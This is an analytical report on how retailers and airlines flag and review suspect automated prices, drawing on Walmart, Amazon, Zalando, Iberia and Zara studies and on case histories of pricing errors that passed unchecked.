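The delays are the most serious problem. The software raised about 85 alerts a day, and reviewers settled about 27. At that rate, the 3,580 alerts without a verdict would have taken more than four months to clear, even if no new ones arrived. A wait of one or two weeks may be acceptable for a slow-selling product, but a popular product listed at a tenth of its proper price would probably sell out in that time.

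The recheck revealed a disagreement about what counted as an error. Reviewers had dismissed alerts when the price and cost were correct, even if the system held an incorrect competitor price. Ramakrishnan and Li counted these as real problems because the incorrect figure could distort a later price. If 49 percent of all 756 false-alarm verdicts were mistaken in this way, false alarms fall to 386 and precision rises to 76.2 percent, still below Walmart's target of 80 percent.

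With a sample of only 100, the adjusted precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 72 to 81 percent. The researchers also rechecked only the dismissed alerts. Reviewers may have wrongly accepted some of the other 869, so a complete recheck could have produced a smaller rise. The 76.2 percent figure is more useful for finding bad data of any kind, but 53.5 percent is probably closer to the share of alerts in which the current price or cost was wrong.

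These numbers also give a rough value for *r*, the share of the flagged loss that reviewers recognise as an error. If the flags contained 1,239 real problems and reviewers accepted 869 of them, they recognised about 70 percent. This counts each problem equally, whatever it would have cost. The reviewers seem to have missed the others because they were checking something narrower than the software was, so clearer instructions might have raised the share considerably.

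Ramakrishnan and Li give no figures for how good the corrected prices were, so the launch is not evidence for or against the fourth premise. It also provides little evidence about the live check, because staff did not review its alerts thoroughly and only some led to a price correction. Walmart was using its weakest detector to block prices, its most drastic action, and had no reliable count of how many of the blocked prices were correct.

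### A ceiling for marketplace sellers

Walmart can check its own prices against what it paid for the goods, but it has no reliable cost or stock figures for its marketplace, where independent sellers set the prices. In 2023, Sarpal and colleagues described a separate system for marketplace offers. It receives about 100 million updates a day to sellers' prices and to the comparison values, and it recalculates a price ceiling after most of them.

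Walmart's earlier method multiplied a single comparison value by a set number, so a wrong value gave a wrong ceiling. The new system uses several values and tries to remove the bad ones first. Suppose a toaster costs 40 dollars in Walmart's stores and 42 on its website, and the manufacturer's list price is 44. The software has also matched the toaster with the wrong product on a competitor's site. With a multiplier of 1.5, the ceilings would be:

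| Method | Competitor's price recorded as $400 | Competitor's price recorded as $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor's price alone | $600 | $6 |
| Average of all four values | $197.25 | $48.75 |
| Average without the wrong value | $63 | $63 |

With a ceiling of 600 dollars, an offer at 200 dollars stays on the site, while with a ceiling of 6 dollars, the software removes every normal offer for the toaster. Averaging all four values reduces the damage but still lets through an offer at 190 dollars in the first case and removes a reasonable one at 50 dollars in the second.

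To find the wrong value, the software uses models that measure how close competitors' prices, past prices and other marketplace sellers' prices are to one another, after allowing for normal differences. For example, delivery costs tend to make prices on competitors' websites higher than prices in Walmart's stores. Another model then sets the weight of each remaining value for that type of product. The software multiplies the weighted average by a number that managers choose to set how far above a reasonable price an offer may go.

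Sarpal and colleagues tested this on 128,000 products with at least one suspicious comparison value. Recall rose from 51 percent under the old method to 72 percent under the new one, and precision rose from 84 to 86 percent. The new method also reduced the typical gap between the estimate of a reasonable price and what customers had paid from 50 percent to 19 percent. A plain average of all the values reduced this gap to 28 percent, so most of the improvement came from no longer relying on a single figure.

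More than 90 percent of the catalogue has no benchmark, which is the average price in past orders, because nobody has bought those products recently, so the results may not hold for them. Some products also have only one comparison value, which the software can check only against that value's own history.

### Review when a seller disputes a removal

When an offer is above the ceiling, the software removes it from the website and notifies the seller, without requiring review by Walmart staff. The seller can lower the price or dispute the removal. If the lowered price is under the ceiling, the offer returns automatically. If Walmart finds the disputed price reasonable, staff raise the ceiling by hand, and every other offer under the new ceiling returns as well.

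This is a form of exception review in which the people affected help choose the exceptions. This helps because sellers know their products, have a reason to complain about mistakes, and cost Walmart nothing until they complain. One successful dispute can also correct the ceiling for every seller of a product.

But disputes expose only ceilings that are too low. If the ceiling on the toaster is 600 dollars, a seller who charges 200 has no reason to report it, and customers don't know that a ceiling exists. Even when a ceiling is too low, many sellers may not dispute it. Someone who earns 5 dollars on each toaster and sells 20 a day loses 100 dollars each day a dispute lasts. Cutting the price by 2 dollars costs only 40 a day and brings the offer back at once. To Walmart, the cut would look like a seller correcting a price, although the original price was reasonable.

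For this reason it helps that Walmart also reviews removals nobody has disputed. Sarpal and colleagues planned for an operations team to check up to 50 removed offers a day, chosen to cover many kinds of products. These checks measure precision but not recall, because they include no offers that stayed on the site.

The researchers wrote rules to label the new models' training data automatically, rather than relying on human verdicts. In their experience, people judge prices less reliably than they judge images or text, which fits the mislabelled alerts in Walmart's earlier system. One rule marks a competitor's price as wrong if it is too far from the average price customers have paid.

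The system only checks for high prices, so it won't catch a 40-dollar toaster listed at 4 dollars. Sellers have to rely on their own limits to prevent that. Walmart's *Repricing during item setup* explains that sellers who use the company's repricer can set a minimum and maximum price for each product.

### Price limits on Amazon

Amazon's free repricer similarly requires a minimum price for each product and makes a maximum optional, according to Amazon's *Automate pricing*. Sellers can set it to match, undercut or stay above a competing price, and it usually updates prices within 15 minutes.

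The minimum matters because a repricer can reach a very low price in small steps. Suppose two sellers' repricers take turns undercutting each other by 1 percent every 15 minutes. The price of a 40-dollar toaster falls below its 25-dollar cost in about 12 hours, and no single change is large enough to look like a mistake. A minimum of 28 dollars would stop the fall, but a minimum of 1 dollar, entered just to complete the form, would not.

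Amazon's *What is Automate Pricing?* explains that the repricer also compares each offer with Amazon's own high-price limits, even if the seller has set no maximum. Amazon therefore protects customers from high prices by default, but protection from low prices depends on the minimum the seller enters.

Amazon also deactivates listings whose price it suspects is an error, whether or not the seller uses its repricer. A notice quoted by Seller_wM0nLLkM8WJfx, in *What does this mean?*, a post on Amazon's seller forum, gives three examples:

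- a price below the minimum the seller has entered
- a price above the maximum the seller has entered
- a price much higher than recent prices on Amazon or elsewhere

The seller then has to review the price on a page called Pricing Health and reinstate the listing. An email quoted by Seller_DGBIl7qlgUC59, in *Help*, includes at most 100 of the affected listings, so a seller with a faulty repricer and thousands of products could not rely on the email alone. The email also gave a price of 58.61, while this seller's live listing was at 36.95. The price may have changed after Amazon's check, which would make it hard for the seller to tell what had gone wrong.

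According to the Bundeskartellamt (2025), Germany's competition authority, Amazon removes offers with "pricing errors" but keeps those with "significantly high" or "uncompetitive" prices on the site with less visibility. These offers can't become the Featured Offer, which customers get when they click "Buy Now". Amazon may also show them less prominently in search results and exclude them from advertising.

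For the Featured Offer, Amazon's *Product Pricing API and Notifications FAQ* defines the main comparison values:

| Comparison value | What it is |
|---|---|
| Competitive external price | The lowest recent price at a reputable retailer outside Amazon |
| Average selling price | The average that customers paid on Amazon over the last 60 days, leaving out promotions |
| Price by Amazon | The highest price in the last 14 days for the product when Amazon itself sold it |
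| List price | The retail price suggested by a manufacturer, supplier or seller |

The external price can come from a near-identical product of another brand or from a different pack size. If another shop sells a 6-pack of hand sanitizer for 12 dollars, Amazon can calculate 2 dollars per bottle and compare a 12-pack against 24 dollars. If it mistakes the 6-pack for a 12-pack, it compares against 12 dollars instead, and a normal offer at 24 dollars appears to be twice the competing price.

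Sellers report problems of this kind, though their posts are anecdotes and usually lack Amazon's side. In *Listing de-activated due to potential high pricing error*, someone replying to Seller_GK5kQEXpZI6fr wrote that Amazon still used the low prices of its own old offers as a maximum, years after it had run out of stock. The seller bought one product from its manufacturer for £4, but Amazon's limit was £2.80. In *Potential pricing errors offer deactivation notification in Pricing Health*, a bookseller complained that Amazon deactivated their listing for a book when its price rose from £64 to £104, although Amazon itself sold the book for £104. Amazon may have compared the new price with the seller's earlier one. Modern Retail (2023) reported similar complaints, particularly from sellers of collectibles, for which good comparison prices are likely to be scarce.

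Sellers who use another company's repricer may have two sets of limits, one in the repricer and one in their Amazon account. Suppose a seller lowers the toaster's minimum price to 27 dollars in the repricer but leaves it at 30 on Amazon. When the repricer sends a price of 28, Amazon deactivates the listing, even though the seller wanted this price.

Repricing companies disagree about whether sellers should also store price limits on Amazon. Aura recommends against it because its software can't read those limits, which may conflict with its own. *Potential pricing errors*, a help page from Repricer.com, calls Amazon's limits a "safety net" and very useful. Aura's advice avoids false alarms but leaves the seller without a second minimum price if the repricer fails. Keeping both sets of limits provides that protection, but the seller has to update them together. Setting Amazon's minimum slightly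 below the repricer's would prevent most conflicts and still block a price of 4 dollars.

Regulators have objected to Amazon's upper limits because Amazon competes with the sellers whose prices it restricts. In its preliminary assessment, the Bundeskartellamt argued that sellers could not see how Amazon calculated the limits and that the limits often left them unable to cover their costs. In February 2026 it banned Amazon from controlling sellers' prices on its German site, except in narrow cases such as excessive pricing, and ordered it to repay about 59 million euros (Retail Systems, *German regulator bans Amazon price controls and orders €59m repayment*). Germany's Federal Court of Justice will hear the case on 26 January 2027 (Schebitz, 2026, *BGH verhandelt über Preiskontrollen bei Amazon*). In Japan, Amazon has loosened its price rule for sellers after a review by the country's competition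 authority, Seyfferth reported in November (2026, *Amazon Japan lockert die Preisregel für Verkäufer*).

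## What people do with flagged cases

Walmart's reviewers dismissed about three in ten of the real problems in their queue. Ramakrishnan and Li did not report whether the reviewers' corrections led to better prices. To find out, a firm has to compare what a person's price earned with what the software's price would have earned in the same period. Zalando did this in two randomised experiments, and at least two airlines have run their own tests.

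### Zalando's managers and their discounts

Every week, Zalando's software chooses a discount between 0 and 70 percent for each product in each country, within hard limits such as a maximum weekly price change. A category manager, responsible for a group of products such as men's tall boots, can then replace the software's discount with a deeper one, which must be the same in every country. According to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, these overrides covered about 7 percent of daily prices, and the products involved brought in 15 percent of revenue and 7 percent of profit.

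An average category has about 39,000 products, and managers pick the ones where they think they can do better than the software. They override some prices because of a new trend or overstocking that the software has not detected. In interviews, managers also said they distrusted the software because they couldn't see how it reached its prices.

Because the managers chose their own cases, the experiments tested overrides rather than exception review as a whole. A reviewer who must take whatever the software flags will often know less about the product than a manager who picked it. But some flagged prices are obvious mistakes, which are easier to improve than a reasonable discount.

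Huelden and colleagues started with a pilot. Zalando's software predicted the profit margin at its own price and at the manager's price, and ranked the overrides by the difference. To limit business risk, the pilot included only the worst-ranked half of the overrides. It covered 32,897 products in 12 countries for 15 days. The researchers sorted the products into groups so that customers would seldom switch between groups, then blocked the overrides in a random half of the groups without the category managers' knowledge.

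The main experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked overrides regardless of their rating. The table shows what happened to products with an override when the researchers blocked it.

| Overrides blocked | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot (worse-rated half only) | +36% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Main experiment, all overrides | +15% | −39% | −38% | −13% (uncertain) |
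| Main experiment, worse-rated half | +15% | −27% | −21% | +11% (uncertain) |
| Main experiment, better-rated half | +15% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The paper reports the price effects as differences in logarithms and describes them as 30 percent for the pilot and 14 percent for the main experiment. The exact percentages are 36 and 15.

The 237 percent figure exaggerates the effect because the researchers divided the change in profit by a small number, the profit with the overrides in place. That profit was small because losses in part of the pilot sample partly cancelled out profits in the rest. In the main experiment, blocking the worse-rated overrides changed profit by 11 percent, with a margin of error of about 19 points either way. The pilot's overrides also cut prices more deeply, by about 26 percent compared with 13 percent in the main experiment. The evidence that the worst overrides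 lose money is therefore good for the pilot but weak for the main experiment.

The better-rated overrides clearly made money, since blocking them and keeping the software's price reduced profit by 32 percent. Blocking all overrides could have had any effect from a 29 percent decrease in profit to a 4 percent increase. On average, the managers' overrides raised sales a great deal, but it is unclear whether they raised profit.

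Huelden and colleagues believe hard limits explain why the software would rate a manager's price highly and not choose it. If the software may cut a price by only a certain amount each week, it can't go straight to a much deeper discount, even when it predicts that one would do better, but a manager can. The researchers did not test this explanation. If it is right, some of the most valuable cases for a person to review are those where a limit is holding back the software's price, like the hotel rate that stayed at its maximum for five weeks.

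One likely reason for the bad overrides is that managers set the same discount for all countries. When the researchers blocked overrides, discounts for the same product varied more from country to country. A manager who sets a discount with German customers in mind may be discounting more than necessary in Italy.

Two weeks is also a short time to judge a fashion discount. The shop still has to sell the boots that customers did not buy at the higher price, perhaps at a deeper end-of-season discount. If the profit figures leave out that later cost, blocking the discount looks better than it is.

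### Tests on live flights

Zeni (2003), in *The value of analyst interaction with revenue management systems*, describes a US Airways experiment designed to separate the analysts' contribution from that of the revenue management system. Zeni concludes that the analysts' work increases revenue by up to 3 percent. That figure covers everything the analysts do, not only their response to unusual flights.

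Koupriouchina's *Judgmental adjustments in revenue management* (2019) lists Zeni's study among five that found human judgement valuable in airline forecasting. Another of the five, by Mukhopadhyay, Samaddar and Colville (2007), evaluated analysts' adjustments to forecasts of passenger demand.

A later test at the Spanish airline Iberia gives less support to the analysts. In *Proving the performance of a new revenue management system*, Talluri, Castejon and colleagues (2009) compared four ways of controlling the same flights. One was Iberia's existing mix of software and analysts. The other three, a prototype the researchers had developed over two years and systems from two vendors, ran almost without human attention. The four alternated weekly for nine months, all with the same overbooking limits.

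Each system ran for only about nine weeks of the nine months, too few for good and bad weeks to average out. The researchers therefore compared each week's revenue per seat with that of the same week a year earlier. They subtracted the growth on other Iberia flights in the same markets, since those flights used the existing system throughout.

| System | Growth on test flights | Growth on comparison flights | Difference |
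|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system with analysts | 16.4% | 14.2% | 2.2 points |
| Researchers' prototype | 15.4% | 9.4% | 6.0 points |
| First vendor | 18.3% | 16.5% | 1.8 points |
| Second vendor | 10.8% | 9.6% | 1.2 points |

In the weeks when analysts controlled the test flights, the comparison flights were under the same system, so the difference should have been close to zero, but it was 2.2 points. Part of that may be due to extra effort, since the analysts knew the airline was testing their work, and the rest is presumably chance. The differences of 1.8 and 1.2 points for the two vendors are too close to 2.2 to show that the analysts did better or worse than full automation.

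Only the prototype did clearly better, and its developers also ran the test. Its algorithm differed from the one the analysts used, so its lead could come from better software rather than from working without analysts. The Iberia result is still a useful check on Zeni's figure, because how much an analyst adds depends on how well the system performs alone.

Tom Bacon, an airline consultant, argues that analysts are needed mainly when the market changes. Bacon's example in *Why being passive can be unhealthy for revenue management* is a sudden rise or fall in demand, to which a model trained on past bookings adjusts slowly. Bacon also admits that analysts' overrides are often too frequent or too large. Few airlines may be able to check whether theirs are, since Bacon says in *How to forecast more accurately* that airlines don't always measure forecast accuracy in a disciplined way.

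### Large and small adjustments

Overrides of sales forecasts are easier to study than overrides of prices. A company can keep both the original forecast and the revised one and see which was closer to actual sales, but a shop that changes a price never learns what the old one would have earned.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of the four, planners' adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy most, while smaller ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve a forecast than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

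The companies differed widely in how often they adjusted forecasts. In Fildes and Goodwin's *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, the food manufacturer's planners changed 91 percent of the software's forecasts, so they were hardly working by exception. The retailer's four forecasters changed about 8 percent of more than 26,000 forecasts a week. That is about 520 changes per person, which leaves less than five minutes for each in a 40-hour week, even if they spent no time on the forecasts they left alone.

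*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), a newer analysis of about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, is less favourable to the planners. It found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products.

The size of an adjustment probably matters because planners tend to have better reasons for large changes. A planner who doubles a forecast usually knows about something the software doesn't, such as a large order or a promotion. A planner who adds 3 percent may only be reacting to last week's sales, which the software has already taken into account. *Judgmental adjustments*, from OTexts' forecasting textbook, recommends adjusting a forecast only when the model lacks important information, and avoiding small changes.

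Hotel data fit this explanation. Koupriouchina, van der Rest and Schwartz (2023), in *Judgmental Adjustments of Algorithmic Hotel Occupancy Forecasts*, analysed 20 million forecasts from 1,752 hotels. More frequent overrides were associated with better forecasts for group bookings and during special events, but worse ones for guests who book individually. A hotel that negotiates with a wedding party may know its plans long before the rooms appear in the system, but it has no such knowledge of 40 separate travellers. The study did not randomly assign how often hotels overrode forecasts, so some of the pattern may have other causes, such as managers making more changes when demand is already hard to predict.

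Zalando's results are evidence against judging overrides by size alone, since a large override can be wrong if it was made without good information. In the main experiment, blocking the better-rated overrides raised prices by 15 percent, as did blocking the worse-rated ones, but only the better-rated overrides had clearly increased profit.

### How far out a threshold should sit

Whether an override helps depends on how far off the software's price was, because the reviewer's replacement price has an error too. Suppose reviewers' prices are typically 5 dollars away from the best price, and the cost of a wrong price grows with the square of the error, as in the model that Garcia and colleagues used for hotels. If the software's price is 10 dollars off, an override reduces the squared error from 100 to 25. If the software's price is only 3 dollars off, an override by an equally skilled reviewer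 raises the squared error from 9 to 25.

The cost rule for reviews can include the harm *h* that a flag does when the price is correct. Here that harm is *q*, the chance that the reviewer changes a correct price, times *k*, the cost of doing so. The threshold becomes

*p* > (*c* + *qk*) / (*L* + *qk*)

where *p* is again the probability that the price is wrong, *c* the cost of a review and *L* the loss it would prevent.

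For the 500 toasters at 30 dollars, the threshold was 0.13 percent when only the reviewer's time counted as a cost. If reviewers also wrongly change one correct price in five, at a cost of 1,000 dollars each time, the threshold rises to 7.5 percent. The firm should then stop flagging most of the doubtful cases, even if its reviewers have time for them, because those reviews would cost more than they save.

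A firm therefore has a reason to set a wider threshold than the cost of staff time alone would justify. It can also reduce *q*, as the UK's statistics office did when it told its staff to accept a flagged price unless they had firm evidence against it. With that rule, a firm can flag fairly small deviations without prompting small, unhelpful changes, although it still has to pay for the reviews.

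The right threshold also depends on what the reviewer knows. A hotel might flag modest deviations for groups and events, where its staff have information the system lacks, and only extreme ones for ordinary weeknights. The exact threshold matters little for obvious mistakes such as the 4-dollar toaster.

### Rare errors and frequent false alarms

Reviewers can also miss errors because errors are rare among the cases they check. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one image in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner and answer that nothing is there.

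For a price reviewer, the comparable figure is the precision of the flags, or the share that are real errors. If the software selects well, errors can be common in the queue even when they are rare in the catalogue. About half of the alerts in Walmart's daily check were real errors, so the effect of rarity would have been small there. It could have been large at the UK statistics office, where staff accepted about 100 flagged prices for each one they rejected.

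This is another drawback of a loose threshold. In the earlier example of a retailer with 1,000 wrong prices a day, a loose threshold flagged 10,890 prices, including 900 of the wrong ones, and a strict threshold flagged 500, including 400 of the wrong ones. If reviewers missed errors at the rates in the luggage experiment, they would find about 756 of the 900 and at least 372 of the 400. They would still find about twice as many errors with the loose threshold if the firm had enough people to examine all 10,890 cases, so the errors reviewers miss would not alone justify the strict threshold.

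False alarms cause a different problem by leading people to ignore warnings. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people a task on a computer and interrupted them with alarms, some false. Most participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. If they thought one alarm in four was real, they ignored about three quarters of them, including real ones.

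If reviewers did the same with flags that are 40 percent precise, they would open only 40 percent of the cases. Recall would then fall from 80 percent to 32 percent, unless they could tell from the summary which cases to open. A reviewer who dismisses a batch of flags without looking behaves like the participants who ignored alarms.

Neither experiment involved price reviewers, so the percentages are only a guide. Unlike someone searching an image, a price reviewer can compare the cost, the past price and a competitor's price. They also usually have more time than someone responding to an alarm in the middle of another task.

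*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examined how managers at the fashion chain Zara responded to software that recommended clearance prices. In countries where Zara owned the shops, managers were 6.8 percent more likely to depart from a recommendation for each additional price they had to set, and their departures were larger. They tended to fall back on their old method, which focused on how quickly stock would run out instead of on revenue. Managers of franchised shops showed a weak tendency to follow the software more when they were busy. A long queue can therefore lead to too many overrides in one team and too few in another.

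### Explanations and second reviewers

One reply to these findings is that reviewers would do better with a clear explanation of each flag. The way software presents a figure affects what people do with it. In *Hotel revenue-management forecasting*, Schwartz and Cohen (2004) gave 57 experienced hotel revenue managers identical forecasts on four interfaces. Managers with a slow, "deliberate" computer and no chart adjusted the forecasts about half as much as one of the groups with a fast computer, so at least some managers were reacting to the display.

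People may also anchor, or stay too close to the first number they see. *Impact of Cognitive Biases on Revenue Management Overrides* (2024), based on interviews with 20 revenue managers for the hotel trade association HSMAI, identified anchoring and overconfidence as the main biases. A flag that shows yesterday's price gives the reviewer a useful comparison, but also an anchor. If yesterday's price was wrong too, the reviewer may restore an error.

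Zara tested two changes to what its managers saw. It first displayed the revenue measure the software was trying to maximise, which had no significant effect on how often managers followed the recommendations. It then added a reference point so they could tell whether a figure was good or bad. With both changes, franchise managers followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often than before, from a base of 46.4 percent. By the same logic, "the price fell to 4 dollars, the cost is 25 and it sold for 40 last week" should help a reviewer more than "error score 12".

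Zara wanted managers to trust recommendations that had raised revenue by almost 6 percent in a pilot. A price reviewer has the harder task of deciding when not to trust the software, and a persuasive explanation can make a wrong price look right. The 2026 system from Sartipi and colleagues explains its output to auditors, but their main results do not show whether the explanations improve the auditors' decisions.

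A second reviewer helps most when the two people make different mistakes. If each misses 30 percent of the errors in the queue, independently of the other, together they miss 9 percent. The second review adds little when both reviewers share a misunderstanding. For example, two Walmart reviewers who both believed a wrong competitor price didn't count as an error would have dismissed the same alerts.

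A second review also takes time from other cases. If reviewers miss a share *m* of errors, the first review finds 1 − *m* of them and the second finds another *m*(1 − *m*). When the queue is full, a second review is therefore a better use of time only if the expected loss in that case is more than 1/*m* times the expected loss in the next unreviewed case. For example, if *m* is 30 percent and the expected loss in the next case is 400 dollars, the expected loss in the case already reviewed must be more than about 1,330 dollars.

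Zalando already has a second layer of human approval, in which pricing managers in each country approve or reject the category managers' discounts in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discount fits the country's targets and don't look at individual decisions, so a bad discount on one pair of boots can pass with the rest of its batch.

Huelden and colleagues suggest using the predicted profit margin as a filter instead, with the software blocking overrides that it predicts will do badly. This takes almost no staff time, and their experiments give it some support. It would be risky for prices flagged as possible errors, though, because the prediction comes from the same demand forecast that set the price. Suppose a fault makes the software predict no sales of a coat at 100 euros, so it cuts the price to 30. When a manager tries to restore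 the 100 euros, the faulty forecast predicts a poor result and the filter blocks the correction. A firm using such a filter would need to exempt cases where the forecast is in doubt, or check those overrides against figures from another source.

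## Single wrong prices that pass the check

Reviewers can correct only the prices they see in time. A wrong price can get past an exception check in five ways:

- Slow growth: the price moves in steps, each too small to cross the threshold.
- Wrong comparison value: the figure that the software checks the price against is wrong too, so the price looks normal.
- Missing change: the price should have moved but didn't, so a test for changes has nothing to examine.
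- Wrong in context: the price is within its usual range, but something has happened that makes it unacceptable.
- Too fast or too many: the price crosses the threshold, but the firm takes its loss before anyone can act.

In the model *f* × *r* × *t* × *c*, errors that happen too fast or in too large a number lower *t*, the share of the loss that can still be avoided when the correction takes effect. The other kinds of error lower *f*, the share of the loss that lies in flagged cases.

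| Case | Likely reason no flag helped | Check in place | Time until correction | Units sold | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A book on Amazon, 2011 | Slow growth | Apparently none | Over a week, perhaps seven | None reported | None reported |
| A seller's launch in Sweden | Wrong or missing comparison value | None that caught it | About 24 hours | 760 | About 23,000 euros |
| United Airlines, 2015 | Wrong exchange rate | Unknown | About a day | Tickets for several thousand people | Unknown, but United voided the tickets |
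| Delivery charges on Amazon | Wrong comparison value | Unknown | Several hours | Over 300 by one seller | 2 to 3 pounds per sale |
| Family Dollar in Arizona | Missing change | State inspections | Unknown | Unknown | 300,000 dollars in penalties and legal fees |
| Uber in Sydney, 2014 | Wrong in context | Unknown | Same day | Unknown | Refunds and free rides, amount unknown |
| RepricerExpress, 2014 | Too many | Sellers' minimum prices, which failed | About an hour | Unknown | Up to 30,000 dollars for some sellers |
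| 6pm.com, 2010 | Too fast and too many | Unknown | About six hours | Unknown | Over 1.6 million dollars |
| Mediaworld, 2025 | Too fast | Unknown | 11 days until it wrote to buyers | Unknown | Up to 864 euros per iPad |

The checks are often unknown, so several of these classifications rest only on the most likely explanation. The cases are also unrepresentative, because people are more likely to talk about or report an extreme error, such as an iPad for 15 euros, than a small one, such as a 40-dollar toaster priced at 30 dollars.

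### Slow growth: a book for 23.7 million dollars

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Michael Eisen describes how a colleague tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

Eisen, a biologist at UC Berkeley, watched the listing and worked out the rule behind each price. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, just low enough to be the cheapest. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered, so it needed a higher price to make a profit.

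Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

The table starts from $106.23 and $134.97, the prices to which the sellers eventually returned.

| Round | profnath | bordeebook | Rise since the last round | bordeebook's price compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $106.23 | $134.97 | | 1.00 times |
| 1 | $134.74 | $171.20 | 26.8% | 1.27 times |
| 2 | $170.91 | $217.15 | 26.8% | 1.61 times |
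| 3 | $216.79 | $275.45 | 26.8% | 2.04 times |

A test for price changes of more than 30 percent never raises a flag, however many rounds pass, but a ceiling at twice the starting price raises one in the third round, when bordeebook's copy costs 275 dollars.

From these starting prices, reaching $23.7 million would take about 51 rounds, or seven weeks at one round a day. Eisen did not see the start of the climb, so its actual length is uncertain. When his colleague found the listing, bordeebook's copy cost about $2.2 million, and ten more rounds would raise that almost exactly to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook soon cut its price too.

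The ceiling works because its comparison value stays fixed. A limit of twice yesterday's price would fail here, just as the 30 percent test does. A limit of twice last week's price would work, since seven rounds multiply the price by 5.3.

Each seller probably lost little more than a few weeks' chance of selling one book. The same process costs sellers more when the two factors multiply to less than 1, as with the two repricers that undercut each other by 1 percent, because prices then fall and customers buy at the low prices.

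A ceiling also raises false alarms. Fortune (2020) explains that some marketplace sellers enter an absurdly high price when a product runs out of stock, as an easy way to stop sales. A firm could avoid most of these flags by applying the ceiling only to products it has in stock.

### Wrong comparison value: currencies and delivery charges

Mismatched products can distort a comparison value, as with the earlier 600-dollar ceiling for a toaster on Walmart's marketplace. Currencies are another common source of such errors because software often stores an amount and its currency separately. Suppose a shop sells a toaster for 40 euros in Germany and starts selling it in Sweden, where the right price is about 440 kronor. If someone copies the number 40 into the Swedish listing and the test compares only the numbers, it finds no difference, and the toaster goes on sale for 40 kronor, or about 3.60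 euros.

*Pricing error sold €20,000 worth of products in 1 day*, a post on Amazon's seller forum, may describe a similar mistake. The seller had just begun selling in Sweden and sold 760 units in 24 hours at less than 10 percent of the normal price, 105 of them to one customer. The price did not cover Amazon's charge for storing and delivering the goods, so the seller lost the stock and also owed Amazon over 3,000 euros. A euro price entered as kronor without conversion would be about 9 percent of the right one, which fits, although other mistakes could produce the same figure.

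The seller asked why Amazon's system had not caught the error, given that the same products had sold for years in other countries. A check based on each country's own price history would have had no data on the first day in Sweden. Converting the German price to kronor would have provided a price to compare against.

A check can also miss an error that arises after the check has run. In February 2015, United Airlines' Danish website sold first-class tickets from London to the United States, some for less than 100 dollars. United blamed an outside software company for applying a wrong exchange rate and said it had filed its own fares correctly. If so, a check on the filed fares would have passed them all, because the error arose later, in the conversion to Danish kroner. United would have had to check the amount customers were about to pay to catch it.

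A wrongly added delivery charge can have the same effect as a wrong exchange rate. Several sellers on Amazon's British site reported this fault in replies to Seller_12pMeBWoPHK1S, in *Possible Pricing Error*. One said that Amazon's data feed had added a delivery charge to offers with free delivery, and that the seller's repricer had subtracted the charge from the price of the goods.

Suppose the repricer is set to match a rival's total price of £5.16, and the feed wrongly gives the seller's own delivery charge as £4.49. The repricer prices the item at 67 pence to bring the total to £5.16, but customers pay only the 67 pence. If the repricer also applies the seller's minimum to the total, a minimum of £5 does not stop the sale, because the false total is above it.

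The seller who described the fault was selling £6 items for 67p. They made more than 300 sales, expected to lose £2 to £3 on each, and had no stock left. They turned off the repricer and uploaded new prices every half hour until 10 that evening. They expected Amazon and the repricing company to blame each other. This is only the seller's account, but another person in the discussion independently described false delivery charges that kept appearing on their listings and disappearing.

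### Missing change: the old price on the shelf

If a supplier raises the toaster's cost from 25 to 45 dollars and the update never reaches the repricer, the shop keeps selling it at 40 and loses 5 dollars on each one. A price floor set at cost does not prevent this, because the repricer still has the old cost.

The best-documented cases of missing changes come from American discount stores, where the outdated price is on a paper label. In a deposition cited in St. Louis Magazine's *Dollar General’s deceptive pricing has Missouri AG pushing for restitution*, a Dollar General pricing officer indicated that headquarters sends new prices electronically to the registers in all its stores. The article suggests that the mismatches arise because clerks do not always change the shelf labels. If the register price of a toaster rises from 40 to 44 dollars and the label stays at 40, a check on register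 prices shows an ordinary 10 percent increase and cannot detect the mismatch, because the data does not include the label.

Arizona's investigation of a rival chain, Family Dollar, found the same cause. *Attorney General Mayes Secures Consent Judgment Against Family Dollar*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, describes repeated failures in state inspections that compared shelf prices with register prices. One recurring reason was that the company changed register prices before staff updated the shelves. Family Dollar agreed to pay $300,000 in penalties and legal fees, spend another $300,000 on training and oversight, and add 10,000 hours of pricing work a year for two years. It also promised to charge the lower price whenever the shelf and register prices differ.

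The largest dispute is ongoing. In October 2026 the FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection agency, and 20 states sued Dollar General for routinely charging more at the register than it advertised. Ten more states joined the following month (Howland, 2026, *Majority of states now battling Dollar General over pricing practices*). In the earlier Missouri case, Dollar General denied deceiving customers.

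The problem lasted despite repeated warnings. Arshad (2026) reports in *FTC and 20 states sue Dollar General* that the chain had already failed thousands of price inspections, each of them in effect a flag, and paid millions of dollars in state settlements. The settlements focus on the staff time needed to replace paper labels. Pennsylvania's settlement requires the company to have enough staff to update labels at least once a week, and each store to undergo at least two unannounced price audits a year (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Dave Sunday Obtains $1.55 Million Settlement with Dollar General*).

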